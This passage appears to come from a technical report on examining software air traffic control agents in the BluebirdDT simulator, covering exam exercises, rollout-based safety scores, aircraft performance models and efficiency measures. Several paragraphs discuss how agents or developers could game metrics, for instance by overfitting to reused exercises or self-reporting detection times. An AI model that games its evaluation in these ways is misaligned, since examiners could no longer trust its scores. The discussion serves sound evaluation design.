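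Keane and colleagues' assurance case for BluebirdDT sets out the evidence they still need to collect and the thresholds it must meet. They do not yet claim that the simulator is assured. They also assume that they can assess the simulator separately from the agents, but acknowledge that this may be wrong. An agent that trains for thousands of simulated hours could learn to depend on a quirk of the simulation, such as pilots who always react after the same delay, and tests of the simulator alone would not reveal this dependence.

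Evidence that BluebirdDT is good enough for examining agents does not automatically show that it is good enough for other uses. For example, NATS has since configured the same simulator as BLADE, a platform for assessing people who apply to become controllers.

The evidence also does not cover later versions of the software. Digital Catapult's *UK Digital Twin Centre to accelerate digital twin innovation* describes an 11-month project, led by the Alan Turing Institute, on keeping assurance up to date as simulators of this kind change, because current methods are largely static. Until methods for doing this exist, examiners can rerun the replay test after each change to BluebirdDT and record the version number in the exam report.

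### How long an agent may think

A controller has to decide while the aircraft keep moving, but a simulation can be paused until a software agent responds. This happens in BluebirdDT when a developer's program advances the simulation step by step. When BluebirdDT runs as a server, according to Project Bluebird's *The REST API for BluebirdATC*, the simulation advances at regular intervals, so a slow agent's instructions arrive late. An agent that does well in the step-by-step mode could therefore do badly in the server mode.

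Keane and colleagues want each exchange between simulator and agent to fit within one radar update, or about six seconds. An aircraft at 480 knots flies 0.8 nautical miles in that time. If the agent takes 30 seconds to respond, the aircraft will be 4 nautical miles from the position the agent used.

BluebirdDT can also run at about 50 times normal speed for a single sector and up to 200 times for the simplest scenarios. At 50 times, a 30-minute exercise takes 36 seconds. Developers need this speed to train agents that learn by trial and error, and examiners could use it to run one exercise hundreds of times and count rare failures. But an instructor can't follow traffic at that speed, so MBT's graded runs take place in real time.

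The need to run in real time with an instructor contributed to at least one exam failure. In *Exploring the potential of AI*, an interview from CANSO, the trade association for air navigation service providers, Richard Cannon of NATS describes an agent whose planning horizon the team had to shorten to meet this requirement. The agent, which he does not name, then responded quickly but sometimes struggled with long-term planning and teamwork, and it failed the summative exam. Cannon attributes the failure to limited processing power and says that the exam and analytical results confirmed that the design was sound. The team planned to make the code faster and enter the agent again.

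Cannon may be right, but the exam alone can't confirm it because the instructor saw only the version with the shorter horizon. The team could test this by rerunning the same exercises with the full horizon, pausing the simulator while the agent plans, and having instructors grade the recordings at normal speed. If the planning grades improved, limited processing power would be the likely cause of the fail. Otherwise, the method would need more work. The original fail should stand in either case, because a controller must plan well while traffic keeps moving and the agent can't yet do that.

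Examiners should therefore fix a response time in advance and record which computer the agent ran on and how far ahead it planned. Otherwise, a higher grade on a later attempt might come from a faster computer rather than a better agent.

### Which exercises, and who may see them

Developers can run the formative exercises as often as they like, and instructors have used them in workshops to comment on agents' technique. Withholding the summative exercises matters more for software than for trainees, because developers can adjust a program until it handles a particular exercise perfectly.

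A withheld exercise loses some of its value once an agent has sat it. Carvell and colleagues describe one set of three summative exercises for the agents' exams in January and August 2025, so the August exam probably reused January's exercises. Developers had read the instructors' detailed reports between the two exams, so they knew which situations had gone wrong even if they never opened the exercise files. Keane and colleagues mention 12 versions of the Medway assessment and say that a representative test would cover all of them. Examiners who can't cover all 12 should at least use different versions for a second attempt and record who has seen each one. This record is particularly important at Project Bluebird, which recreated the exercises and also builds agents.

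Examiners can also generate fresh exercises. BluebirdDT's generator varies the traffic volume, conflict geometry, weather and sector boundary conditions. Each scenario comes from a numbered random seed, so anyone with the generator can recreate it. An examiner could choose the seeds after the developers had submitted their agent, so the exercises would stay secret even if the method were public.

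Project Bluebird has also tried using large language models to write scenarios from descriptions in words. Keane and colleagues report tests with 2 to 30 aircraft, with results averaged over 10 artificial sectors. OpenAI's GPT-5 met every specification when the program pointed out its mistakes and let it try again. These tests covered things a computer can check, such as the number of aircraft and whether any of them interact. The researchers propose that controllers judge the results of requests such as two aircraft in trail with a third crossing their path.

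The language model places aircraft on a grid with points 20 nautical miles apart, four times the lateral separation minimum. This spacing is fine enough for deciding which aircraft should meet, but too coarse for setting up a crossing where they would pass 3.5 miles apart. Software then has to convert the scenario into detailed airspace, and someone has to check that the conflict remains and that every aircraft can reach its exit level.

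Hand-written exercises are still better for graded runs because instructors know what each one tests and how trainees usually handle it. Generated exercises are more useful when many are needed. If an agent passes three hand-written exercises but fails a hundred generated variations of them, its grades probably overstate what it has learned.

### The open-source release and its competition

Because the college's exercises are proprietary, outsiders can't repeat the 2025 exams. Carvell and colleagues promised an open training sector similar in fidelity to Medway, with ready-made and automatically generated scenarios. Pepper and colleagues planned to release an open version of the simulator in April 2026, without its proprietary and licensed components.

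The open version is now available as BluebirdATC. In June 2026, the front page of Project Bluebird's *BluebirdATC* software repository listed four packages: the simulator, the web interface, a set of environments for training agents, and an optional radar display. The first three have been released as version 0.1.0. A new user can start the display with one command, load a scenario with two aircraft and watch them fly.

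Project Bluebird's *Bluebird Gymnasium* page on the training environments lists five sectors: I, X, Y, Xplus and Springfield. I, X and Y are simplified shapes. Springfield may be the more detailed sector that Carvell and colleagues had in mind, though the page does not describe it. Medway is not on the list. Developers can therefore use BluebirdATC to learn the interface and compare agents, but running an agent in BluebirdATC is not the same as entering that agent for MBT. The replay results apply to the college's exercises and the copy of ACE, so they are not evidence about the open sectors.

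The repository also announces the AI(r) Traffic Controller Challenge, a competition for agent developers. The announcement gives no dates, scoring rules or results, and none appear to have been published elsewhere. If the competition ranks agents by automatic measures, such as losses of separation or fuel burn, the winner could still fail MBT on Safety, because instructors mark down separation that depended on luck.

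## Scoring safety when aircraft do not behave as planned

A run without a loss of separation can still earn a poor grade for Safety, because instructors also judge whether separation depended on luck. Examiners could hold an agent to any of three standards:

- No loss: the run contained no loss of separation.
- No predicted loss: after each clearance, the aircraft would have stayed apart if all of them had flown as expected.
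- Ensured separation: after each clearance, the aircraft would have stayed apart even if they had strayed from the prediction and the agent had given no further instructions.

Predictions reveal some problems that a count of losses of separation misses. Suppose an agent leaves two aircraft on course to meet and turns one away with a minute to spare. The run contains no loss, but for several minutes a simple prediction would have shown one coming. Such a prediction still assumes that aircraft perform normally, so it would show no problem with BAW123 climbing through AEU666's level if the average climb was fast enough.

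Instructors grade ensured separation, which Carvell and colleagues describe as a plan that stays safe regardless of the weather, the pilot's response time or any other source of uncertainty. An agent could therefore complete its 2025 exam runs without a loss of separation and still receive an unsatisfactory grade for Safety. Two of the MBT criteria, MBT.SAFETY.003 and 004, specifically require techniques that ensure lateral and vertical separation.

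*Building Trustworthy Cognitive Monitoring for Safety-Critical Human Tasks* (2025) takes a similar view to the college's in its discussion of how to evaluate human controllers. It warns that an exercise without a collision is not automatically a success, and says controllers should allow for a possible loss of communication whenever they issue a clearance.

A strict standard makes sense because controllers repeat their habits. If a technique fails one time in four, an agent will probably avoid a loss of separation when it uses the technique once, but has only about a 24% chance of avoiding one over five uses. The outcome is even less informative in the college's exercises, because they have no random variation and a climb that clears another aircraft by one second will do so every time.

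### A climb with 40 seconds to spare

Suppose AEU666 is level at FL330 and BAW123 is at FL290. The lateral distance between them will fall below 5 nautical miles in four minutes, and BAW123 has to reach FL340 by then. At 1,500 feet a minute it climbs the 5,000 feet in 3 minutes 20 seconds, which leaves 40 seconds to spare. The agent clears it to climb.

Now suppose the pilot takes 20 seconds to begin. That leaves 220 seconds for the climb, so BAW123 has to average at least 1,364 feet a minute. Suppose also that climb rates for this type of aircraft follow a normal distribution with a mean of 1,500 feet a minute and a standard deviation of 200. The required rate is 0.68 standard deviations below the mean. About 25% of climbs are slower than that, and in those cases the two aircraft lose separation.

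An aircraft climbing at the average rate would still arrive with 20 seconds to spare, so a tool that checks only the expected path would report no problem. The size of the risk also depends heavily on assumptions that neither the agent nor the examiner can be sure of.

| Assumptions | Share of climbs that fail |
|---|---|
| 20-second delay, mean 1,500 feet a minute, standard deviation 200 | 25% |
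| The same with no delay | 11% |
| The same with a 40-second delay | 50% |
| The same with a standard deviation of 100 | 9% |
| The same with a standard deviation of 300 | 32% |
| The same with a mean of 1,400 feet a minute | 43% |

If the agent clears BAW123 only to FL320 until the two aircraft have passed each other, every figure in the table becomes zero, and the clearance is safe whatever BAW123's climb rate.

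A straight climb can also ensure separation if there is enough time. With a 40-second delay and a climb rate of 900 feet a minute, three standard deviations below the mean, BAW123 would need about 6 minutes 15 seconds to reach FL340. If the aircraft were still ten minutes from losing lateral separation, the agent could reasonably let BAW123 climb. An examiner should therefore object to the small margin rather than to the use of a straight climb.

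### Turning the standard into a score

A program can extend this calculation to a whole sector by simulating many possible futures, called rollouts. It would work as follows:

1. After each clearance, save the position and instructions of every aircraft.
2. Draw a wind, a climb or descent rate for each aircraft and a reaction delay for each pilot.
3. Run the traffic forward with the agent's planned clearances, and note whether any two aircraft lose separation.
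4. Repeat with fresh draws and report the share of rollouts that contain a loss.
5. Do the same again with no further instructions from the agent.

Both shares are necessary because a plan can depend on a later instruction. Suppose the agent plans to check BAW123 two minutes into the climb and stop it at FL320 if it is below FL313. By then, the agent can identify any climb too slow to reach FL340 in time, and the aircraft still has room to level off, so the planned rollouts will contain almost no losses. But if the radio fails, the aircraft won't receive the instruction to stop, and the share returns to 25%.

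Keane and colleagues describe a measure called technical safety, which BluebirdDT calculates alongside losses of separation. It projects the aircraft forward with wide margins for uncertainty and checks for proof that they will stay apart without further intervention, so the result is closer to a yes or no than to a percentage.

*Plan-and-Avoid*, a 2026 paper on planning emergency landings among other traffic, similarly adds a margin to the distance the planner has to keep, based on a limit on each aircraft's position error. For example, if each position could be wrong by up to half a mile, a planner would keep 6 miles between aircraft to be sure of 5. The method allows errors of any distribution, whether or not the two aircraft's errors are related. If each aircraft's error stays within its limit 99% of the time, both do so at least 98% of the time.

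Margins are closer to what instructors mean by ensured separation. If safety is scored by the share of rollouts that fail, people may negotiate over how small a risk is acceptable, and a clearance that fails once in 500 rollouts still relies on chance. The share is more useful to developers because it shows whether a new version is safer and which assumption matters most. An exam report could give the margin result as evidence for the Safety grade and put the shares in an appendix.

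The margins still need a sensible width. Keane and colleagues expect an agent to maintain the separation minima at all times, but on their other measures they propose that it match experienced controllers. This standard allows for the fact that the technical safety measure may flag some clearances that good controllers issue. Running the measure on those controllers' traffic before scoring an agent would show how often this happens.

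#### Conflicts the agent inherits

If two aircraft enter the sector on crossing tracks at the same level, rollouts without further instructions will show a predicted loss of separation before the agent acts. Penalising the agent for this would be unfair, but ignoring it would excuse an agent that never acts. The examiner can compare the rollouts from just before and just after each clearance to see whether the agent made matters worse. To identify an agent that waits too long, the examiner can separately record how long each inherited conflict remained unresolved and how close the aircraft were by the end of that time.

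#### Agents that do not plan ahead

Some agents have no plan that the examiner can roll forward. *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes Hawk, a rules-based agent from Project Bluebird that does not plan beyond its next clearance. The examiner can still run Hawk's traffic forward without instructions. To obtain the other share, the examiner would have to run Hawk itself inside each rollout so that it could respond to the simulated aircraft.

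Running these rollouts takes a lot of computing. At 50 times normal speed, a 15-minute rollout lasts 18 seconds, so a thousand rollouts for a single clearance would take one machine five hours, plus the agent's own processing time. The examiner could spread the work over many machines after the exam, or restrict it to clearances that an instructor has questioned.

#### How bad a loss is

The share of rollouts with a loss of separation does not reflect how serious each loss is. If BAW123 starts climbing 20 seconds late and climbs at 1,300 feet a minute, it is near FL338 when its lateral distance from AEU666 falls below 5 miles, and it regains 1,000 feet of vertical separation 11 seconds later. If it climbs at 1,000 feet a minute instead, it is only about 330 feet below AEU666 when the lateral distance falls below 5 miles, and it is still climbing towards it.

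Operational measures take severity into account. According to *Time to Conflict (TTC)* (2024), an internal NATS note on good practice, losses of separation tend to serve as a proxy for mid-air collision risk, and NATS scores each one using a Risk Analysis Tool. Researchers sometimes sort events into grades instead. *Transformer-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Separation Assurance in Structured and Unstructured Airspaces* (2026) tests agents that control low-altitude traffic by changing its speed, and counts predicted conflicts, losses of separation and near mid-air collisions separately.

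Neither approach would penalise an agent whose aircraft stayed apart by luck, so neither can replace ensured separation, but both can make the rollouts more informative. For each loss of separation, the program could record the smallest vertical and lateral distances and how long the aircraft remained too close. It could also sort the results by type of encounter, since MBT has separate criteria for catch-up (MBT.SAFETY.005), crossing (006) and head-on (007) encounters. Sorting would show, for example, whether an agent handles crossings well but misjudges every catch-up.

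### BluebirdDT's probabilistic aircraft

The climb rates in the example above are invented. BluebirdDT has a model that uses radar records of flights over the UK to estimate how much real aircraft vary.

The model builds on the Base of Aircraft Data (BADA), a set of equations and aircraft parameters that Eurocontrol maintains. BADA calculates a climb or descent from an aircraft's thrust, drag, mass and speed. For a given type of aircraft and set of conditions, it always produces the same path. Real paths vary with an aircraft's exact mass and how its pilot prefers to fly, neither of which controllers know.

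Hodgkin, Pepper and Thomas (2025), in *Probabilistic Simulation of Aircraft Descent via a Hybrid Physics-Data Approach*, used 116,066 descents by 13 types of aircraft, recorded between July and September 2019. Radar data include each aircraft's height, speed and rate of descent but not its drag. The researchers therefore rearranged BADA's energy equation to find the drag that would have produced the descent they observed. This gave them two curves for each flight, one for drag and one for airspeed, both as functions of height. They then broke down each curve into an average and a few standard shapes. For drag, the formula is

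D(h) = μ(h) + α₁φ₁(h) + α₂φ₂(h) + …

Here D(h) is the drag at height h, μ(h) is the average drag at that height for the aircraft type, and the φ terms are shapes that all flights of the type share. The weights α₁, α₂ and so on describe one flight. The formula for airspeed has the same form.

For each aircraft type, the researchers fitted a probability distribution to the weights. To simulate a new flight, the program draws a set of weights, builds the two curves and puts them into BADA's equations, which keep the result physically plausible. The model for climbs works in the same way but varies thrust instead of drag. Climbs also need a model of this kind. *Conditioning Aircraft Trajectory Prediction on Meteorological Data* (2026), a later paper by the same three researchers, compares BADA's standard climb for the Boeing 737-800 with 50 real climbs and concludes that BADA alone cannot capture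 the variability.

#### How closely simulated descents match real ones

The most detailed validation figures are for descents by the Boeing 737-800, the most common aircraft in the London Area Control Centre's airspace. Pepper and colleagues compared how long simulated and real flights took to reach the bottom of their descent.

Keane and colleagues report a Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance of 0.158 between the simulated and real descent times. This is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, and it means that at some point the share of simulated flights that had finished descending differed from the share of real flights by about 16 percentage points. The Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which the simulated times would have to move to match the real distribution, was 31.8 seconds. For rates of descent, the Wasserstein distances were 180 feet a minute at higher levels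 and 187 at lower levels.

Pepper and colleagues also tested the model as an ordinary predictor, using its average settings to forecast real flights over one week.

| Average error for descending Boeing 737-800s | BluebirdDT | BADA |
|---|---|---|
| Airspeed, knots | 16.8 | 23.0 |
| Rate of descent, feet a minute | 566 | 1,009 |

The model is clearly better than BADA, but the test week, which began on 1 July 2019, falls within the same three months as the training data. The comparison therefore can't show how well the model would do in winter, when winds and temperatures are different.

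It is harder to say whether the match is good enough for a safety score. Keane and colleagues set no pass mark for the two distances and have so far judged the match by whether the distributions look alike and whether the results improve on their own earlier ones. In the climb example, if the mean climb rate were wrong by 180 feet a minute, the true share of failures would be 59% or 6% instead of 25%, depending on the direction of the error. This is only an illustration, because the published distances are for descents and could reflect a difference in spread as well as in the mean.

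Calibration, which Keane and colleagues also propose, is a more useful test for this purpose. If the model gives a range that should contain 95% of flights, about 95% of real flights should fall within it. A safety score depends mainly on the slowest climbs and longest delays, so the examiner should check calibration at those extremes and separately for each type of aircraft.

#### The exams did not use this model

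In the college's exercises, BluebirdDT moves the aircraft using its copy of ACE, the college's predictor, which does not include this variation. The figures for Boeing 737-800 descents are therefore not evidence of how aircraft behaved in the 2025 exams. Carvell and colleagues list scenarios with probabilistic aircraft as future work, after the release of an open training sector.

For now, instructors have to imagine what might have happened if an aircraft had climbed more slowly. An examiner could support their judgement with rollouts that a program calculates from the log after the graded run. The run itself would still use ACE, so the exam would not change. Because ACE and the probabilistic model may give the same aircraft different average climb rates, the program should take the average from ACE and only the spread from the probabilistic model. Otherwise, the examiner might criticise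 the agent for a climb that did not happen in the graded run.

Using probabilistic aircraft in the exam itself would make it more realistic but harder to keep fair. One agent might get a fast BAW123 and another a slow one, and some of the conflicts the exam writers intended might disappear. Using the same random draws for every agent would make the exam fair, but an instructor would still see only one version of events.

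### How Mallard checks its own plans

Mallard, the agent for airspace with predefined GPS-guided routes, applies a version of the rollout test before it issues a clearance. Kent and colleagues explain that Mallard simulates up to an hour ahead, including aircraft due to enter the sector within 15 minutes. It runs each plan under expected conditions, with varied wind and with delayed pilot responses. It also simulates 15 minutes without radio, in which every aircraft continues on its last clearance and stays in its lane. Mallard accepts a plan only if all aircraft stay apart in every simulation.

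A straight climb for BAW123 would fail the no-radio simulation if it needed a later instruction to stay safe. Mallard also makes its plans less sensitive to timing by tying instructions to events. For example, it would tell BAW123 to begin its second climb after passing AEU666, rather than at a set time. If a headwind delays AEU666 by 30 seconds, the second climb begins 30 seconds later.

#### The lane arithmetic

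Mallard separates aircraft laterally by moving them onto parallel lanes 3.5 nautical miles either side of the route's centreline, so the left and right lanes are 7 miles apart. The routes require a navigation standard called RNAV 1, under which Kent and colleagues assume that an aircraft stays within 1 mile of its lane. If both aircraft drift the full mile towards each other, they are still 5 miles apart, which is the minimum separation. Both aircraft have to move, because each lane is only 3.5 miles from the centreline.

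RNAV 1 requires an aircraft to be within 1 mile of its track for 95% of its flight time, so it does not guarantee the 5 miles, contrary to what Kent and colleagues write. If each aircraft only just met the standard and the errors were independent and normally distributed, two aircraft flying abreast would be less than 5 miles apart about 0.3% of the time. That figure would rise to 2.5% if their errors were always equal and opposite. A shared crosswind that pushed both the same way would not change their spacing. Aircraft with GPS usually keep much closer to their track than the standard requires, so the real risk is probably far smaller.

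The arithmetic also applies only after both aircraft have reached their lanes. Two aircraft flying directly towards each other at 480 knots close at 16 miles a minute. If both turn 30 degrees to the left, they pass at half the distance at which they turned, ignoring the time the turn takes. If they turn when they are 12 miles apart, they pass 6 miles from each other. If both pilots respond 20 seconds late, they turn less than 7 miles apart and pass at 3.3 miles, which is a loss of separation if they are at the same level.

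Mallard's simulations of delayed responses could catch this, but only if the delay is long enough. With a 5-second delay, the aircraft would still pass more than 5 miles apart, and the plan would look safe. An examiner should therefore ask whether Mallard simulated delayed responses and how long the delays were.

### What the checks can miss

#### Errors that go together

Suppose three separate climbs in a sector each have a 25% chance of ending in a loss of separation. If the losses are independent, 58% of rollouts contain at least one, but fewer than 2% contain all three. If the climbs instead fail together because a warm day slows them all equally, only 25% of rollouts contain a loss, but each of those contains all three. A score that counts rollouts with at least one loss therefore improves, even though three losses in one rollout have become much more likely. Keane and colleagues describe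 drawing a performance for each aircraft when it appears, which would not by itself reproduce the shared effect of a warm day. Basing the draws on the weather, as Hodgkin, Pepper and Thomas do in their 2026 paper, could help.

Wind raises the opposite problem. Two aircraft flying on fixed headings in the same wind drift by the same amount, so the distance between them is unaffected. A program that draws a separate wind for each aircraft would predict false conflicts. If the two winds were wrong by 20 knots in opposite directions, the predicted spacing would be off by 2.7 miles after four minutes. Each rollout should therefore use the same wind for nearby aircraft, adjusted for differences between altitudes.

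Errors also persist within a single flight. A heavy aircraft, for instance, climbs slowly all the way up. If a program drew a new climb rate for BAW123 at every six-second update, the fast and slow draws would largely cancel out, and the share of failures in the example would fall from 25% to roughly one in 50,000. BluebirdDT avoids this mistake by drawing an aircraft's weights once, but anyone who writes their own rollouts can easily make it.

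#### A wrong model of uncertainty

Hodgkin and colleagues designed the probabilistic model to produce realistic traffic, and some of their choices are less suitable for a safety test. They kept only enough standard shapes to explain 80% of the variation in the curves, so simulated flights are smoother than real ones. They also discard any simulated curve that goes more than 5% beyond the extremes in the training data. This still allows a wide range of descents for the Boeing 737-800, which has 41,011 recorded descents. The Beechcraft King Air 200 has only 257, so its data probably don't include the kind of descent that happens once in a thousand flights.

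The data also exclude moments when an aircraft was descending at less than 500 feet a minute, the minimum rate in UK airspace. This removes the start of each descent and the levelling off at the end. A late or hesitant start therefore has to come from the simulated pilot's delay, which the examiner sets.

Even the form of the distribution is uncertain. Pepper and colleagues describe it as a mixture of several bell curves, while Keane and colleagues say their version of BluebirdDT uses a single one. Hodgkin and colleagues had expected a single bell curve to be too simple for descents. The difference might be small, but anyone who publishes a safety score should state which version produced it.

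A wrong model is hardest to notice when the agent and the examiner both use it. Mallard tests its plans in BluebirdDT, and Kent and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the simulation would affect its decisions. If the examiner's rollouts use the same aircraft model and delays, Mallard will score well even where those assumptions are wrong. The examiner should use different assumptions and withhold them from the developers, much as the college withholds its summative exercises. Repeating the rollouts with slower climbs and longer delays would also show which clearances are safe only under the original assumptions.

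Sampling can also let unsafe plans pass. If Mallard simulated ten random futures for each plan, a plan with a 5% chance of a loss would pass 60% of the time. Because Mallard stops searching as soon as it finds a plan that passes, the more plans it tried, the more likely it would be to accept one that passed by chance.

#### Radio failures and misunderstandings

Mallard's no-radio simulation cuts off every aircraft in the sector at once, but losing contact with just one can be worse. Suppose the agent plans to turn AEU666 away and then climb BAW123. If neither aircraft hears its instruction, BAW123 stays at FL290 and the two remain apart. If only AEU666 misses its instruction and the agent climbs BAW123 anyway, they may lose separation. Mallard's event-based triggers offer some protection if the climb is set to wait until AEU666 has turned. The examiner can test this by cutting off the aircraft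 one at a time.

The simulated aircraft also keep following their last clearance for the full 15 minutes, but a real pilot without a radio follows a published procedure. Under the long-standing international rule, an aircraft under radar control keeps its last assigned level and speed for seven minutes and then reverts to its flight plan. BAW123 might therefore leave FL320 and climb to its planned level. This is harmless if the aircraft cross after four minutes, but if they cross after ten, stopping BAW123 at FL320 no longer ensures separation. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Radio Communication Failure Procedures* (2025) is a safety notice on the subject for all UK air traffic units, controllers and pilots. Rollouts should follow whatever procedure is in force.

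Kent and colleagues also assume that aircraft comply with their clearances. A pilot who mishears "FL320" as "FL330" would climb to AEU666's level, and varying the wind or climb rate would not reveal this danger. Stopping BAW123 at FL320 ensures separation if it climbs slowly or starts late, but not if the pilot mishears the level. A controller cannot reasonably plan every clearance as if the pilot might do something else, so misheard clearances belong in a separate test of how the agent recovers from them.

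#### Too much caution

An agent can avoid nearly all of these risks by keeping aircraft much further apart than necessary, and a score based only on safety would reward this. Procter and colleagues asked controllers to comment aloud as they watched Hawk. The controllers objected when it treated a faster aircraft behind a slower one as a risk. The speed difference was 12 knots, which one of them called "basically nothing". At that rate, the gap shrinks by only 3 miles in 15 minutes.

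The same thing can happen to the score. If the program allows for an error of 10 knots in each aircraft's speed, an aircraft catching up with another at 12 knots could be closing at 32 knots, which would shrink the gap by 8 miles in 15 minutes. Two aircraft 12 miles apart would then fail the test, although a controller would have plenty of time to deal with them and might well see no conflict.

Examiners can find such errors by running the score on logged exercises that instructors have already assessed. They would look for clearances that the instructor criticised but the score passed, and those that the instructor considered sound but the score flagged. The second kind also matter because an agent trained on an overcautious score will learn to turn aircraft that it should leave alone.

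## Scoring planning and coordination between sectors

An overcautious agent can score well for safety and still send flights on long detours, fill the frequency with needless instructions, and deliver aircraft to the next sector at the wrong level. Instructors assess these faults under Planning, Controlling and Coordination. A program can measure many of them from the log, but an agent with a poor plan can do well on any single measure.

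### What instructors look for in a plan

The ten Planning criteria in MBT roughly follow the order in which a controller works. The controller interprets the traffic, predicts how it will develop, finds conflicts, chooses solutions, and issues clearances in a sensible order and in good time.

A conflict found early can be resolved with a smaller turn and a shorter detour. Suppose AEU666 has to pass a point 5 nautical miles to one side of its present track. With 30 miles to go, a turn of about 10 degrees is enough, and flying out and back adds 0.8 miles to the route. With 10 miles to go, the turn has to be 27 degrees and the detour adds 2.4 miles.

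Early positioning means moving an aircraft before it is urgent, to leave room for a later climb or descent. Carvell and colleagues quote an assessor who cited this in August 2025 as evidence that Hawk was planning ahead. The assessor also noted that Hawk used safe initial levels until it had confirmed that further levels were safe.

Acting early is not always better, because a prediction made 15 minutes ahead may be wrong and the conflict may never arise. Clearing BAW123 to FL320 and reviewing the climb later is a plan, even though it postpones a decision. The instructor has to judge whether the aircraft were safe in the meantime and whether the agent left itself enough time to complete the plan.

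The agent should prioritize tasks by how soon it has to act, which may differ from the order in which things would go wrong. Suppose two aircraft will lose separation in eight minutes, and one level instruction at any time in the next five will prevent it. A third aircraft will leave the sector in eight and a half minutes but has to begin a long descent within two and a half, so the descent should come first. A program can check this by recording, for each clearance, how much longer the agent could have waited.

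A good plan also avoids creating new conflicts later. Kent and colleagues give the example of two aircraft flying head-on towards each other. Turning them onto new headings resolves the conflict but puts one of them in the path of a third aircraft. Mallard therefore simulates the whole sector again after each change to its plan. It resolves the earliest conflict first, because doing so may remove later conflicts or create new ones. This order is sensible for planning, but the clearances may need to be issued in a different order.

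#### Telling Planning from Controlling

An instructor can separate faults in Planning (foresight) from faults in Controlling (technique) by pausing the replay when the agent issues a clearance and asking whether it was a good instruction for the traffic at that moment. If it was not, the fault belongs under Controlling. To assess Planning, the instructor can then go back several minutes and ask whether the agent should already have acted.

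An agent might foresee a crossing ten minutes ahead but turn AEU666 too little and need two more turns to resolve the crossing, which shows good planning but poor technique. Another agent might notice the crossing with two minutes left and resolve it with one accurate turn of 40 degrees, making up for the lack of a plan with good technique.

The published criteria for Planning and Controlling overlap. MBT.PLAN.010 requires timely clearances, while MBT.CONTROL.016 requires the controller to consider timeliness when making decisions. MBT.PLAN.007, on implementing an appropriate solution, could just as well be listed under Controlling. Instructors who grade the same exam should agree beforehand where a late clearance counts. Otherwise, one may lower the Planning grade and another the Controlling grade for the same event.

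Some faults belong under both headings. Procter and colleagues report that controllers watching Hawk could not understand why aircraft AKK8 was still flying on an assigned heading when it could have returned to its own route. They called this "over controlling". Hawk had started the manoeuvre properly but apparently had no plan for ending it. Measuring the extra distance flown might reveal this fault, but counting conflicts would not.

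### Measures from the log

Pepper and colleagues write that BluebirdDT already calculates the rate of fuel consumption, the UK's 3Di inefficiency score, compliance with coordination and the number of clearances. An examiner would have to write programs to calculate the other measures in this table.

| Measure | Definition | How an agent with a poor plan could score well |
|---|---|---|
| Response time | Time from when a standard predictor first shows a conflict to the clearance that removes it | It turns aircraft at every faint sign of a conflict |
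| Clearances | Number of instructions issued per aircraft | It leaves aircraft at unsuitable levels because moving them takes instructions |
| Reversals | Instructions that undo an earlier one before the reason for it has passed | It persists with a bad first choice |
| Extra distance | Distance flown in the sector minus the shortest distance from entry to exit | It never turns aircraft and holds them at low levels instead |
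| Fuel | Total fuel burned between entry and exit | It keeps aircraft high and leaves the next sector to get them down |
| 3Di score | A weighted sum of extra distance and level flight below the requested level | It starts every descent at the last possible moment |
| Secondary conflicts | Conflicts that the predictor shows after a clearance and did not show before it | It pushes the new conflict across the sector boundary |

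#### Response time

An examiner can't observe when an agent detects a conflict. If the agent reported the time itself, a developer could improve the score by having it report each conflict just before acting on it. It is safer to measure response time from when a standard predictor, the same for every agent, first shows that the two aircraft will come closer than the separation minima.

If the agent supplies a plan, the program can also record when a solution first appears in it. An agent that plans a turn immediately and issues it five minutes later has a long response time but has planned well. Hawk would get no credit for planning under this measure because it does not plan beyond its next clearance. Procter and colleagues point out that controllers can still judge from the history of Hawk's clearances whether it behaves as though it had a plan.

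#### Clearances and reversals

Controllers try to give as few instructions as they can, since each one takes up the pilot's attention and time on the frequency. Carvell, De Ath and colleagues (2026) show in *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control* that an agent can depart far from this practice. They trained agents by trial and error to steer two aircraft along their routes in 30-minute runs, turning them 10 degrees at a time.

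The researchers first rewarded the agent only for staying near the route and leaving by the correct exit. It issued an average of 113 instructions per run, many of them left turns followed by right turns. The researchers then added a penalty for issuing an instruction within a minute of the last one, and the average fell to 14.5. Finally, they merged bursts of identical instructions, so that seven 10-degree right turns became one 70-degree turn, and the average fell to 7.2.

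The penalty changed how the agent controlled the aircraft. Merging the instructions halved the count, though it mostly changed how the agent expressed the same manoeuvres. An examiner who wants to assess planning should therefore merge consecutive instructions of the same kind before counting them. The unmerged count is still useful for measuring the load on the radio frequency.

The results were less impressive once the agent also had to keep the two aircraft apart. The agent with merged instructions needed only seven instructions in the illustrated run, but the reported average over 100 runs was 81.2. At ten seconds for each instruction and readback, that average would occupy the frequency for more than 13 minutes of a 30-minute run, with only two aircraft in the sector. Examiners should look at the spread over many runs rather than rely on a single example.

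Reversals are a sign that an agent is correcting itself or has no settled plan. The definition must exclude normal manoeuvres, such as turning AEU666 back towards its route after it has passed behind BAW123, which completes the plan. An agent's rules may also keep the count low. Once Mallard has moved an aircraft to the right to resolve a conflict, its rules forbid moving it back to the left until the two aircraft have passed. Mallard would therefore make few reversals even if its first choice was poor.

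#### Distance, fuel and secondary conflicts

Extra distance and fuel should be read together, because an agent can reduce one by increasing the other. If BAW123 stops at FL320 until AEU666 has passed, neither aircraft flies any further, but BAW123 spends longer at a level where it burns more fuel. Turning AEU666 instead adds distance but spares BAW123 the extra time at that level. Total fuel is a better measure than fuel burned per minute, since an aircraft that slows down may burn less each minute but take longer to cross the sector.

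Fuel use can be compared fairly only between aircraft that leave the sector in the same state. An aircraft that is still 2,000 feet too high at the boundary may have used less fuel than one that completed its descent. The examiner should report fuel use only for flights that met their exit conditions, along with the number of flights that did not.

If an agent resolves a conflict by instructing both aircraft, the predictor may show a secondary conflict after the first instruction that disappears after the second. The program should therefore wait until the agent has given both instructions before comparing the predictions. It should also continue each prediction for some minutes beyond the sector boundary, because otherwise an agent could improve its score by sending two aircraft into the next sector on crossing tracks.

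Pepper and colleagues acknowledge that such numbers don't show whether an agent's intentions were appropriate. In an exam, they are probably most useful for showing the instructor where to look. If an agent issued six times as many clearances as trainees usually need in the same exercise, the instructor can replay that part of the run and find out why.

### What the 3Di score counts

NATS uses the 3Di score to measure how efficiently aircraft fly through UK airspace. A perfect flight scores zero, and higher scores are worse. *Understanding how the 3Di score works* (2021), a short industry guide, describes a perfect flight as a continuous climb to the level the airline requested, a direct route, minimal holding, and a continuous descent.

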